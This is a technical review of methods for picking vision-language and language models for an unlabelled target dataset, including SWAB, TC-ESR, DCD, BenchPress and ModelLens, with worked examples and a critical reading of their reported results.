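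For the rest of this branch, SWAB runs ModelGPT on the shifted captions. To train ModelGPT's linear model, SWAB also shifts each source dataset's captions, using gap vectors from the other source datasets.

Yi and colleagues found that a separate gap vector for each class worked better than one average vector per dataset, with a top-5 recall of 0.474 against 0.443. They also standardise each dataset's image vectors and text vectors separately, so that each dimension has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This should already remove much of the offset that all the classes share, leaving mainly the differences between classes to correct.

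The correction can't change the spread of a class's captions, because it moves them all by the same vector. If half of the laboratory's photographs will be blurred, for example, the shifted captions will still have only the variation found in the original sentences.

### Transferring ranks

The other branch of SWAB transfers ranks. For each source class, it ranks the VLMs by the share of that class's images that they classify correctly. It then estimates a model's rank on each target class with the same kind of weighted average:

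estimated rank on j = kₜ · Σᵢ γᵢⱼ · rᵢ

Suppose a model ranks 2nd on skin cancer, 8th on moles and 20th on normal skin. Its estimated rank is ⅔ · 2 + ⅓ · 8 = 4 on "tumour" and ⅓ · 8 + ⅔ · 20 = 16 on "healthy tissue". SWAB averages these to get an overall estimate of 10.

Ranks on single classes can be misleading, because a model that labels every photograph "skin cancer" gets all the skin cancer images right and ranks first on that class. Averaging over the target classes reduces this problem, since the same model gets every image in the other classes wrong.

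SWAB combines the two branches with a Borda count, a voting method that scores each candidate by its position on each ballot. The two rankings are the ballots, each weighted one half, and the lowest total wins. For example, a model ranked 3rd by captions and 9th by transferred ranks scores 6, which beats a model ranked 1st and 13th, which scores 7.

The two rankings must be on the same scale for this to work. Yi and colleagues leave the factor kₜ out of their equation for transferred ranks because it doesn't affect the order of the models, but it would affect the total. With nine target classes, the transferred ranks would lie between about 0.1 and 4.8, and would count for little when added to caption positions from 1 to 43. An implementation therefore needs to convert the transferred ranks to positions before adding them, as the name "Borda count" implies.

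### Why the weights cancel

The overall estimate of 10 is also the plain average of 2, 8 and 20. This is not a coincidence of the numbers. Averaging the estimated ranks over all the target classes gives:

(1/kₜ) · Σⱼ (kₜ · Σᵢ γᵢⱼ · rᵢ) = Σᵢ rᵢ · (Σⱼ γᵢⱼ) = (1/kₛ) · Σᵢ rᵢ

The first step changes the order of the sums, and the second uses the rule that the weights from each source class sum to 1/kₛ. The transport costs no longer appear, so the result is the same for any transport matrix with uniform margins. The laboratory would get the same ranking if it replaced "tumour" with "aeroplane". According to these equations, the weighted ranks are identical to the average rank over source classes, which Yi and colleagues use as a baseline and consider inadequate.

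The gap vectors don't have this problem. Their average over the target classes is fixed in the same way, but SWAB applies each vector to the captions of its own class.

Yet the paper reports different scores for weighted ranks and average ranks. Its appendix explains how this is possible, because the implementation departs from the equations in two ways:

- Before the transport step, it discards every source class whose name has a similarity of 0.5 or less to all the target names.
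- When transferring ranks, it uses partial optimal transport, which moves only 90% of the goods. The warehouses no longer have to be emptied, so the plan can leave out the most expensive deliveries.

Either change can prevent the cancellation. In the skin example, partial transport would reduce the total mass sent from "mole" from 0.33 to 0.23, because sending mass from "mole" to "healthy tissue" has the highest transport cost in the plan. The model's average rank would change only from 10 to 10.2. The filter can have a much larger effect. If there were a fourth source class, "aircraft", on which the model ranked 34th, the plain average would be 16. The filter would discard "aircraft" because its name is unlike either target name, and the average would return to 10.

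Yi and colleagues say that partial transport worked better than full transport for ranks, but they don't report how much each change contributed. Partial transport can raise a class's weight to at most about 1.11 times its equal share, because each remaining class sends at most that share and the total is 0.9 instead of 1. Most of the selection by similarity must therefore come from the filter, which either keeps or drops each class. They say they use the filter partly to save computing time.

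The filter could matter a lot because a few large datasets dominate the plain average. Of the 2,279 classes in the 23 datasets, 1,000 belong to ImageNet, which may be why average rank and ImageNet accuracy have the same top-5 recall, 0.443. The tissue-slide dataset has only two classes, so it makes up less than 0.1% of the plain average, even when the target is another medical dataset. If the filter kept those two classes and discarded most of the others, their share would be far larger.

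### The original results

The 2024 paper reported these averages for 43 models and 23 datasets. Kendall's correlation again covers only the models in both top fives.

| Method | Top-5 recall | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.443 | 0.267 |
| Average rank over source classes | 0.443 | 0.246 |
| ModelGPT | 0.446 | 0.270 |
| SWAB, only rank transfer | 0.487 | 0.296 |
| SWAB, only caption correction | 0.474 | 0.316 |
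| SWAB | 0.504 | 0.318 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest because Kwon and colleagues found that information about the target had leaked into the tests. SWAB's recall fell to 0.474 after they fixed the leak.

Even SWAB's original gain over ModelGPT was modest. SWAB correctly identified 58 of the 115 entries in the true top-five lists, and ModelGPT identified about 51. The result did not depend on the eight added models, since SWAB's recall on the original 35 was 0.498 and ModelGPT's was again 0.446.

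Yi and colleagues also tested the two branches separately. Replacing average ranks with weighted ranks raised recall from 0.443 to 0.513 but lowered the correlation from 0.246 to 0.217. At that recall, the weighted ranks alone found 59 of the 115 models, one more than the complete method. Adding the captions improved the order of the models found.

Recall can rise while the correlation falls, because the correlation defaults to zero when a method finds only two of the five best models. If the method then finds a third but puts two of the three pairs in the wrong order, its correlation drops to −0.33.

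With text scores alone, correcting the captions raised the sum of recall and correlation from 0.277 to 0.451. Most of this increase came from the recall gain described above, as correlation rose only from 0.061 to 0.080.

### When one name has two meanings

SWAB assumes that classes with similar names have similar gap vectors and similar model rankings. This is plausible for "skin cancer" in two collections of skin photographs, but less so when the images come from different kinds of camera or scanner. The assumption can fail completely when a class name has two meanings.

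Suppose a radiology department wants to sort kidney scans into "normal", "cyst", "tumour" and "stone", and one of the source datasets contains photographs of building materials, including "stone". MPNet produces the same vector for both "stone" classes, so the cost is the lowest possible and the filter is certain to keep the class. SWAB would then tend to use gap vectors from colour photographs of rock to correct captions about greyscale kidney scans.

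The transferred ranks could be just as wrong. A medical VLM might rank 40th on photographs of rock and 3rd on kidney scans, but the transfer would use the 40th place to estimate its rank on the scans. The filter might also discard a source class such as "nodule" from a set of lung scans, although its images look much more like the target's. Renaming the target class to "kidney stone" would probably weaken the match with rock, but SWAB would still not take into account that the images are scans, because it computes the transport costs only from class names.

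Yi and colleagues compared gap vectors within ImageNet, where all the images are ordinary photographs, so they did not directly test whether classes with the same name in different datasets have similar gap vectors. The benchmark includes handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, two datasets with the same classes but different kinds of image. When Kwon and colleagues reran SWAB, it chose a model 13.0 percentage points below the best one on handwritten digits and 12.4 points below on house numbers. The most accurate model on ImageNet was 13.0 and 10.6 points below, so SWAB did no better than choosing that model, even with another set of digits among its sources.

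On retina scans, SWAB's choice was 49 points below the best model, barely better than the ImageNet winner, which was 50 points below. The benchmark's only other medical dataset contained tissue slides, and its class names have little in common with the grades of an eye disease.

Kwon and colleagues also tested using class names to weight whole datasets. Across 22 target datasets, they weighted the models' past results by the similarity of class names alone, and the models this selected were on average 6.5 points below the best model. Weighting every source dataset equally did slightly better, at 5.8 points below. SWAB's calculation is different but relies on much the same assumption about names.

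## Weighting past results by the similarity of datasets

A laboratory that has run its model zoo on source datasets can simply choose the model with the lowest average regret on them. With aₛ(m) for the accuracy of model m on source dataset s, bestₛ for the highest accuracy of any model on it, and n source datasets:

average source regret of m = (1/n) Σₛ (bestₛ − aₛ(m)) = average of bestₛ − average accuracy of m

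The average of bestₛ is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest average regret always has the highest average accuracy.

This can favor a different model than average rank does, because it takes into account the size of each difference in accuracy. Suppose model A is one point more accurate than model B on each of twenty everyday datasets but 30 points less accurate on one dataset of retina scans. A ranks higher on 20 of the 21 datasets, but B has the higher average accuracy. Datasets on which the models differ a lot therefore have the most influence.

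Kwon and colleagues tested the rule on Yi and colleagues' 43 VLMs and 23 datasets, using ImageNet only as a source. The models it chose had an average regret of 5.83 percentage points. Dividing each source regret by the spread of the models' accuracies on that source makes the datasets' influence more even, but it raised the average regret to 7.03 points.

The rule selected the same model for 21 of the 22 targets. Leaving out one dataset hardly changes an average over so many, so the recommendation would be almost the same for pictures of pets as for images of stained tissue.

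### Three measures of similarity

In October 2026, Kwon and colleagues proposed giving more weight to source datasets that resemble the target. Their method, Target-Conditioned Expected Source Regret (TC-ESR), needs only a short description and the class names of each dataset. It combines three similarity measures, each between 0 and 1.

The first is the visual domain. A language model reads the descriptions, lists domain families and assigns each dataset to one of them. The tests used seven families, including medical images, satellite images and photographs of single objects. The domain similarity D is 1 if the source and target are in the same family and 0 otherwise.

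The second is the meaning of the class names. The method embeds the names with a text encoder, as SWAB does, and defines the similarity of two names as (1 + cosine similarity)/2. It finds the closest source name for every target name and averages these similarities. It then does the same for every source name, and the class-name similarity L is the mean of the two averages. Using both directions keeps ImageNet from looking similar to every dataset. ImageNet's 1,000 names include a close match for many target names, but most of ImageNet's names have no close match in a small target dataset.

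The third is the fineness of the classes, which Kwon and colleagues call label granularity. Names of car models, for instance, lie closer together than names of everyday objects. With μ for the median cosine distance between the class names of a dataset:

G = 1 − |μₛ − μₜ| / max(μₛ, μₜ)

Medians of 0.3 and 0.6 would give a G of 0.5. This measure makes sense only for ordinary categories, not for counts, distances or grades of disease, and the method also requires at least three classes. If the target doesn't qualify, the method leaves G out. If only the source doesn't qualify, G is 0. The overall similarity is the plain average:

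S = (D + L + G)/3, or (D + L)/2 if the method leaves G out

The zero for G could cause trouble for the hospital. Suppose its best source is PCam, a collection of tissue slides with two classes, and L is 0.7. The overall similarity is (1 + 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.57. A collection of flower photographs with L = 0.6 and G = 0.95 would get 0.52, almost as much, although results on flowers are little help in predicting results on tissue. None of the 22 test targets had this problem, because each target with ordinary categories and a source in its own family had at least one source in that family that qualified for G.

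### From similarities to a choice

A softmax with a temperature λ turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1:

weight of source s = exp(Sₛ/λ) / Σᵤ exp(Sᵤ/λ)

TC-ESR then chooses the model with the lowest weighted average regret. As with equal weights, this is the same as choosing the model with the highest weighted average accuracy, because each dataset's weight is the same for every model.

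The table shows an invented example with three source datasets and a temperature of 0.1.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Equal average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to target | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | | |
| Weight | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | | |
| Regret of model A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.032 |
| Regret of model B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.072 |

B ranks first with equal weights because it does well on two of the three datasets, but weighting by similarity puts A first, since A does better on the dataset most like the target.

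The choice depends on the temperature as well as on the similarities. At a temperature of 0.2 the method still picks A, but at 0.3 the weights are about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15, and it picks B. Kwon and colleagues set the temperature separately for each target, using only source datasets:

1. Treat one source dataset as a pretend target, and calculate weights for the remaining sources at each of eight temperatures from 0.03 to 0.70.
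2. Record which model each temperature would choose, and that model's regret on the pretend target as a share of the spread in accuracy there.
3. Repeat this for every source dataset except ImageNet, and keep the temperature with the lowest average.

### What the ablations show

TC-ESR's average regret over the 22 targets was 4.66 points. Kwon and colleagues ran many ablations, each of which removed or replaced one part of the method to find out how much that part contributed.

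| Version | Average regret in points |
|---|---|
| TC-ESR | 4.66 |
| Equal weights | 5.83 |
| The same weights, shuffled among the sources | 9.08 |
| Without visual domain | 5.91 |
| Without class names | 7.39 |
| Without fineness | 8.22 |
| Fineness from the mean distance, not the median | 7.74 |
| Only the most similar source | 6.43 |
| Only the top few sources, equally weighted | 9.31 |
| Importance of the three measures tuned on the sources | 5.36 |

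The best evidence that the similarities carry information comes from shuffling the weights, which keeps them just as unequal but assigns them to datasets at random. The models chosen with the shuffled weights were almost twice as far from the best model as those chosen with the real weights.

The other results suggest that the method is fragile. Dropping any one of the three measures made it worse than equal weighting. Removing fineness hurt performance the most, even though fineness applies to only 13 of the 22 targets. Switching between the mean and the median of the same distances changed the average regret by three points, although the two are similar summaries. This may be partly because any change to the similarity score can also change the temperatures, including those for targets that don't use fineness.

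Tuning on source datasets doesn't look reliable either. For the version that uses only the top few sources, the researchers used the pretend targets to choose between one, three, five and seven sources. This gave a result of 9.31, worse than the 6.43 they would have got by always using one. They set TC-ESR's temperature with the same kind of procedure.

Kwon and colleagues say they fixed every design choice before evaluating the method on the targets, following standard defaults, and ran the variants afterwards. If so, they didn't pick the best of many results. But the original design beat all of the roughly twenty variants they reported, several of them by a wide margin. When reasonable alternatives differ this much, the advantage of any one design on 22 datasets is probably partly luck, and the gain on new data will probably be smaller. It is more reassuring that replacing the language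 model that assigns the families raised the regret only to 4.83, and that two other text encoders gave 4.83 and 4.88.

### Where the gain comes from

Compared with equal weighting, TC-ESR chose a better model on 15 targets, a worse one on four and an equally good one on three. Most differences were small, and the median gain was about a third of a point. The average gain depends mainly on a few datasets.

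| Target | Regret with equal weights | Regret with TC-ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in street scenes (KITTI) | 32.35 | 12.52 |
| Retina scans | 20.57 | 2.22 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.00 | 17.52 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.04 | 5.87 |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 9.58 | 15.16 |

Without the retina scans, TC-ESR's average regret is 4.78 points, against 5.13 for equal weighting. If we also leave out KITTI, equal weighting does better, at 3.77 against 4.39. Leaving out a method's two greatest successes is harsh, but even if we also leave out TC-ESR's worst failure, house numbers, it leads by only about a quarter of a point.

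When a target had any source in its own family, those sources together received more than 99.3% of the weight, so TC-ESR mostly averages past results within one family. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the top-few version did badly because less similar sources also provide useful evidence, but this fits poorly with how little weight TC-ESR gives those sources. The fixed number of sources is a more likely problem. A medical target has only one other medical dataset in the benchmark, so using the top three would give that dataset the same weight as two unrelated ones.

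With the retina scans as the target, PCam's tissue slides received more than 99.99% of the weight. Removing PCam raised the regret back to 20.57 points, the same as with equal weights. With PCam as the target and the retina scans as its main source, TC-ESR's regret was 5.94 points, compared with 10.46 for equal weighting. This is encouraging for a hospital, but retinas and stained tissue look little alike, and two datasets are too few to show that one kind of medical image is generally a good guide to another.

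The failure on house numbers shows the opposite problem. Handwritten digits have the same class names as house numbers and belong to the same family, so they received most of the weight. This weighting picked a model that was 17.5 points less accurate on house numbers than the best one, which equal weighting had picked.

### Similarity as each model processes it

Yang and colleagues argue that two datasets may be similar for one model and different for another, depending on the model's design and training. Their method, published in February 2026, therefore weights past results separately for each model. It needs a few unlabelled images from the target and from each source, but no class names. They call its measure of the difference between datasets Directional Conductance Divergence (DCD).

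DCD is based on which parts of a VLM's image encoder respond most to a dataset. The encoder processes an image in a series of blocks, and layer conductance measures how much each block contributes to a chosen output number. The calculation starts from a baseline input and turns it into the real image in small steps. For an activation y, one of the many numbers computed inside a block, and an output F:

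conductance of y = Σₖ (sensitivity of F to y at step k) · (yₖ − yₖ₋₁)

Yang and colleagues take the length of the image vector as F, because it requires no labels or text. They average the absolute conductances within each block and then over the images. This gives a profile of the dataset for that model, with one number per block.

With vₜ,ᵢ and vₛ,ᵢ for the target's and the source's values in block i, the remaining steps are:

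1. Weight the blocks by their importance for the target. The weights αᵢ are a softmax of η · uᵢ, where u is the target's profile scaled to length 1 and η controls how unequal the weights are.
2. Calculate the divergence of each source from the target, Σᵢ αᵢ · |vₜ,ᵢ − vₛ,ᵢ| / vₜ,ᵢ.
3. Give each source a weight proportional to exp(−γ · divergence), where γ controls how strongly the closest sources dominate.
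4. Predict the model's rank on the target as the weighted average of its ranks on the sources.

For example, a model that ranked 4th on satellite images and 20th on retina scans would get a predicted rank of 8.8 if those datasets had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the weights were reversed, another model with nearly the same past ranks would get about 15.

### Why direction matters

The divergence depends on which dataset is the target. Yang and colleagues want a source to count as close if it matches the target in the blocks that matter for the target, even if the two differ in other blocks. A source that uses additional blocks could then still be a good guide to the target, though the target might not be a good guide to that source.

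The formula doesn't always behave this way. Suppose an encoder has two blocks, dataset X has the profile (4, 1) and dataset Y has (4, 3). Y matches X in X's main block, so Y should be a good source for X. But with η = 2, the divergence is larger when X is the target (0.38) than when Y is (0.27). X's small value in the second block makes the relative difference there large, and the block weights aren't unequal enough to compensate. At η = 5, the divergences would be 0.05 and 0.18, which is the intended order, but Yang and colleagues tested values only up to 3.5. With more blocks, the entries of the scaled profile tend to be smaller and the weights closer to equal.

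Still, the directional version, DCD, did better in the tests than two symmetric measures of similarity. It scored 0.707 on NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best models are ranked near the top. Both symmetric measures scored 0.64, and weighting all blocks equally gave 0.625.

### Results and costs of DCD

For each of the 21 target datasets, DCD had one unlabelled image from the target and 25 from each source. The first two columns of the table count only models in both the predicted and the true top five.

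| Method | NDCG@5 | Kendall's correlation | NDCG@5 over the whole predicted top five | Targets with the best model ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelGPT | 0.544 | 0.267 | 0.826 | 7 of 21 |
| SWAB | 0.616 | 0.318 | 0.828 | 8 of 21 |
| Average rank within a domain or task group | 0.609 | 0.270 | | |
| DCD | 0.707 | 0.365 | 0.833 | 10 of 21 |

DCD's lead nearly disappears when the score covers the whole predicted top five. DCD found the best model on two more datasets than SWAB, which is promising but could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues don't report regret, so it's unclear how much accuracy a user would lose on the other 11 datasets.

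Kendall's correlation ranged from 0.222 to 0.381 over the values of η and γ they tried, although they describe the method as highly robust to that choice. At the lower end, DCD would be worse than SWAB. They single out η = 2 and γ = 5 for their correlation of 0.365, the same as in the main results, so they may have chosen these settings on the test datasets, which a laboratory without labels couldn't do.

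Using more target images brought little further improvement. This is convenient but strange, since one photograph shows only one of the nine tissue types. Perhaps the profile mainly reflects the general kind of image.

Computing the conductances for all 48 models in the zoo took about 11.2 hours for a single target image and about 180 hours for 150 images. Running all the models on five labelled target images took 2.7 hours. The source profiles can be reused for later targets, but each new target requires computing conductances again for every model. A pathologist who can label even a small sample may therefore save computing time and also get direct evidence of how well the models perform.

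### A property of the datasets or of the model

TC-ESR computes one similarity for each pair of datasets, so all models share the same weights. The user can inspect these weights and object, for instance, that handwritten digits are a poor guide to house numbers. In DCD, similarity depends on how a particular model processes the images. An earlier method, *Task2Vec* (2019), also represents each dataset as a vector, but it was designed to map tasks in general. Its distances between species-classification tasks matched the taxonomic distances between the species.

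Yang and colleagues have some evidence that the similarity of two datasets depends on the model. They ordered pairs of datasets by conductance for different VLMs. The orderings largely agreed between models with the same type of encoder, and agreed much less between models with different types. This shows that the profiles differ between models, but not that the differences help to predict accuracy.

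The researchers also tested more directly, for five models, whether a model's accuracy was similar on datasets with similar profiles. The rank correlations were weak, between 0.01 and 0.13, compared with −0.13 to 0.03 for similarity based on class names. The test isn't ideal, because a model's accuracy can differ greatly between an easy and a hard dataset even if its rank among the models is the same on both.

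TC-ESR doesn't use the photographs, so it misses anything the description leaves out, such as blur. DCD doesn't use the classes, so every profile would stay the same if the laboratory sorted the same photographs by staining quality instead of tissue type, although a different model might be best. DCD also measures how much each block contributes to the length of the image vector, which doesn't affect zero-shot classification because cosine similarity depends only on direction. It therefore relies on the same blocks being important for both the length and the classification.

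### The shared assumption

Both methods assume that models that do well on similar datasets will do well on the target. This idea is much older than VLMs. The survey *Meta-Learning* (2018) describes work from 2003 that finds the past tasks most like a new one and ranks algorithm settings by their results on those tasks. *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection* (2025) describes the same assumption as the basis of the field. SWAB applies the assumption to individual classes instead of whole datasets.

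Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption directly in *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments*. They took 280 models designed to recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras, ranked them on several labelled datasets, and compared each ranking with the true one on the target dataset. The closer a dataset's images were to the target's, measured by the Fréchet distance, the better its ranking matched the true one. The correlation between distance and quality of match was −0.88.

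Sun and colleagues also found that held-out images from the models' own training source, the most readily available data, can be a poor guide. Rankings on these images had a correlation of only 0.32 with the true ranking, compared with 0.82 for rankings on a set of computer-generated people. They suggest that the models may have overfitted to their training source. When they assembled a new test set by sampling more heavily from groups of images that resembled the target, the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.73 for a random mixture of the same datasets.

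All the datasets in that study are for the same task, deciding whether two pictures show the same person, so similarity between the images may be enough. The hospital's source datasets differ from the target in both the images and the task.

### When no source dataset is close

Neither TC-ESR nor DCD has an explicit way to show that all the sources are too different from the target. Their weights depend only on the differences between the sources' similarity or divergence values. TC-ESR assigns the same weights to similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 as to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Adding the same amount to every divergence also leaves DCD's weights unchanged.

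TC-ESR can still move towards equal weighting when no source stands out. The textures dataset was the only target with no source in the same family, and its weights were about as spread out as if eight datasets had been weighted equally. This doesn't help with a target like house numbers, where a source seems similar but is misleading.

Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets*, built in an explicit fallback for choosing language models. For each question in the target dataset, they find the five most similar benchmark questions and predict that a model will be right if it was right on most of them. These predictions are less reliable for unfamiliar tasks, so a regression estimates their reliability p from the target's distance to the benchmarks. If S is the share of questions on which the model is predicted to be right, the corrected score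 is:

S · p + (1 − S) · (1 − p)

With S = 0.8 and p = 0.6, the score is 0.56. With p = 0.5, every model scores 0.5 and the predictions have no effect. The method switches from the model with the best average only if it estimates a probability above 60% that another model will do better.

On 29 datasets with 18 models, the models chosen by the method had an average accuracy of 69.4%. Always using the model with the best average gave 68.8%, and using the best model for each dataset would have given 77.3%. Without the correction and the fallback, the chosen models averaged 67.6%, which is worse than ignoring the target dataset. The full method kept the default model on 48% of the datasets. Knowing the true reliability of the predictions would have raised accuracy to 73.5%, so better estimates of when to trust past results could improve accuracy by more than the method has so far.

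The default model isn't necessarily a safe choice. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical datasets, including satellite and wildlife camera images. On several of these datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

Adding source datasets closer to the target probably helps more than refining the weights. In tests by Shnitzer and colleagues, the correlation between predicted scores and true accuracies approached 1 for the tasks closest to the benchmarks and sometimes fell sharply for distant ones. A hospital with several labelled pathology datasets could treat each one as if it were unlabelled and check whether weighting predicts model performance better than a plain average does. With only one, it would have no comparable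 dataset for this check.

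## Predicting scores from leaderboards and written descriptions

Similarity weighting needs a complete table of scores, with every model run on every source dataset. Leaderboards, technical reports and model pages contain many more scores, but a table built from them is mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, looked for public scores of 188 language models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with 23.3% of the cells filled.

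### Two kinds of empty cell

Each row of the table is a model and each column is a dataset. An empty cell may be in a column where other models have scores, which means somebody has already labelled that dataset, or the whole column may be empty, as it is for the hospital laboratory's photographs.

The average score on a dataset helps predict a model's missing score on it. *ArtifactLinker* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) predicted missing scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for models and datasets on Hugging Face. Predicting the overall average every time gave an MAE of 0.187. Predicting each dataset's average reduced it to 0.128, slightly better than the 0.137 of GPT-5.2 when it wasn't given the other results. A dataset's average can't rank models, since it is the same for all of them, whereas GPT-5.2's predictions had a Kendall correlation of 0.37 with the true order.

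### Why a few scores predict many

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their table of scores has approximately rank 2, so two numbers per model and two per benchmark reproduce most of the differences between models. A model's first number is its general capability, which raises its scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates models that are relatively stronger at coding and long documents from those that are relatively stronger at competition mathematics and web search.

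They give two kinds of evidence for this. When they hid some scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors, two factors gave the smallest error. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation in parts of the table without gaps. The second result is weaker evidence because those parts are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, so five factors would reproduce it exactly, whatever the scores, once each benchmark's average is subtracted.

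Their method, BenchPress, fills the empty cells in four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to its logit, log(s / (100 − s)). Like the probit transform, this stretches the scale near 0 and 100.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its known values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the numbers u for each model and v for each benchmark that best fit the known cells, with a small penalty on large numbers.
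4. Calculate the missing values, and reverse the first two steps to get percentages.

The prediction for model m on benchmark b, on the rescaled logit scale, is:

predicted value = average of m's known values + uₘ₁vᵦ₁ + uₘ₂vᵦ₂

(The original equation also has terms for the overall average and the benchmark's average, but step 2 makes both zero.) The fitting alternates between two ordinary regressions, one that finds the models' numbers with the benchmarks' numbers fixed, and one that does the reverse.

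Suppose a model is on average 1 standard deviation above the other models, and the two products add up to −0.25 for a coding benchmark. The predicted value is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the benchmark's logits have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the predicted logit is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.1, which is a score of 75%.

BenchPress can't fill an empty column, because it would have no average, no standard deviation and no v to work with.

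### How accurate the completed table is

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 when they used each benchmark's average as the prediction. This median can't be compared with the mean absolute errors reported elsewhere in this field, because it doesn't reflect how large the worst errors are. Part of the error also comes from inconsistencies in the recorded scores, since different testing software can shift a score by more than five points.

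In the ranking test, BenchPress ordered pairs of models by their scores on the same benchmark, with at least one of the two scores hidden. It put 83.8% of untied pairs in the right order, equivalent to a Kendall's correlation of about 0.68. It got 92.1% right among pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points, but a user can't tell in advance which pairs are that far apart. Finding the very best models was harder, and the predicted top tenth of a leaderboard typically contained 72% of the true top tenth.

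A more realistic test used 27 newly released models and, for each one, trained BenchPress only on models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, these medians count the known scores as predictions with zero error, so part of the improvement from five scores to ten comes from adding more zeros. For a model with 30 scores, ten of them known, the median over all 30 is roughly the lower quartile of the errors on the 20 scores that were actually predicted.

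The same applies to the finding that a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predict its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose those five using the same table they tested on, and they recommend choosing again for any other table.

BenchPress provides a useful warning of unreliable predictions. A second model estimates each prediction's risk of error from how much several methods' predictions differ and how many related scores are available. The 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk had a median error of 1.8 points.

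### Real and hidden names

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores. For each score, they gave it the target model's known scores and the results of the five most similar models. One version of the prompt used the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the other replaced them with labels such as "Benchmark A".

| Predictor | Names | Median error in points |
|---|---|---|
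| GPT-5.5 | Real | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | Hidden | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | Not used | 4.63 |

The numbers in the two prompts were the same, so the names account for the difference of 1.2 points. Names can help legitimately, because they may let GPT-5.5 draw on background information about what a benchmark tests or which models are good at coding. But all the hidden scores came from public sources, so GPT-5.5 may also have memorized some of them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. To the extent that GPT-5.5 memorized scores, 3.50 is too optimistic for predicting unpublished ones.

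*Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) had language models predict a range for the performance of algorithms that infer causes from data. To check for memorised results, it compared predictions on well-known datasets with predictions on newly synthesised ones. Claude did best, but only 39.4% of its ranges contained the actual result. Its predictions got much worse on synthetic datasets for only one algorithm, LiNGAM, which has the most extensive benchmark literature, as would be expected if Claude had relied on remembered results for LiNGAM.

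### ModelLens

To rank models on a dataset with no recorded scores, a method needs other information about the dataset. *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on 1.62 million records from Hugging Face, the Open LLM Leaderboard and Papers with Code, a site that collected results from research papers. The records cover 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets, so fewer than one in 200 possible model-dataset pairs has a score.

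ModelLens represents a model by a learned vector for its identity, the words in its name, a text encoder's vector for its description, its size and its architecture family. It represents a dataset by a learned identity vector and a vector for its description. It also takes the task and the performance measure into account, because models may rank differently on accuracy and F1. The score for ranking has two parts:

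score = general strength (size, family) + match (model, dataset, task, measure)

Raw results on different measures aren't comparable, so the network learns mainly from the order of the models within each combination of dataset, task and measure. When model A did better than model B, one of the training penalties is:

penalty = log(1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

The penalty is 0.13 if the network scores A two points higher and 2.13 if it scores B two points higher.

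A new dataset or model has no learned identity vector, so it gets a shared "unknown" vector instead. During training, the network replaces each identity vector with this "unknown" vector 10% of the time, which forces it to learn to rank from descriptions and the other features.

Cai and colleagues withheld 609 datasets from training and compared the predicted rankings with the published results. The table gives Kendall's correlation, weighted towards the top of the ranking.

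| Method | Weighted Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|
| ModelLens | 0.745 |
| ZAP, an earlier neural network using model and dataset features | 0.253 |
| Task2Vec, rankings from the nearest datasets | 0.227 |
| Largest model first | 0.059 |
| Most downloaded model first | −0.104 |

Using size and downloads as baselines probably makes ModelLens's advantage look larger than it is. In another test with 2,764 new datasets, ModelLens scored 0.817, but three other methods that learn from both the table and descriptive features scored between 0.79 and 0.80. Ordinary matrix factorisation, which is close to what BenchPress does, scored 0.726. It has no information about a new dataset, so its ranking presumably reflects each model's general quality. If so, most of ModelLens's success in that test could come from identifying models that are good overall, and average past performance would have been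 a fairer baseline.

ModelLens did less well on eight image datasets that include textures, pets and satellite photographs. Its average correlation was 0.369, compared with 0.229 for LogME, which requires target labels, and 0.201 for asking GPT-5 directly. Adding features from running the candidate models on the target images raised ModelLens's correlation to 0.609, so leaderboard records don't replace running the models when a laboratory has photographs.

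Cai and colleagues also used ModelLens to choose six language models for a system that sends each question to one of them. On a set of search-engine questions, replacing the system's original six models with these raised the share of exactly correct answers from 38.8% to 52.4%. Replacing the original six with newer models from the same families raised it to 50.8%, so most of the gain came from using newer models.

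### Predicting from a description

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model can predict a score from a written description alone. They collected 2,290 GPT-4 and GPT-4o results from research papers. For each result, another language model described the task, data source, scoring and prompt, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. GPT-5 then predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

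| Predictor | MAE, 2023–2024 results | MAE, 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the test scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of the most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

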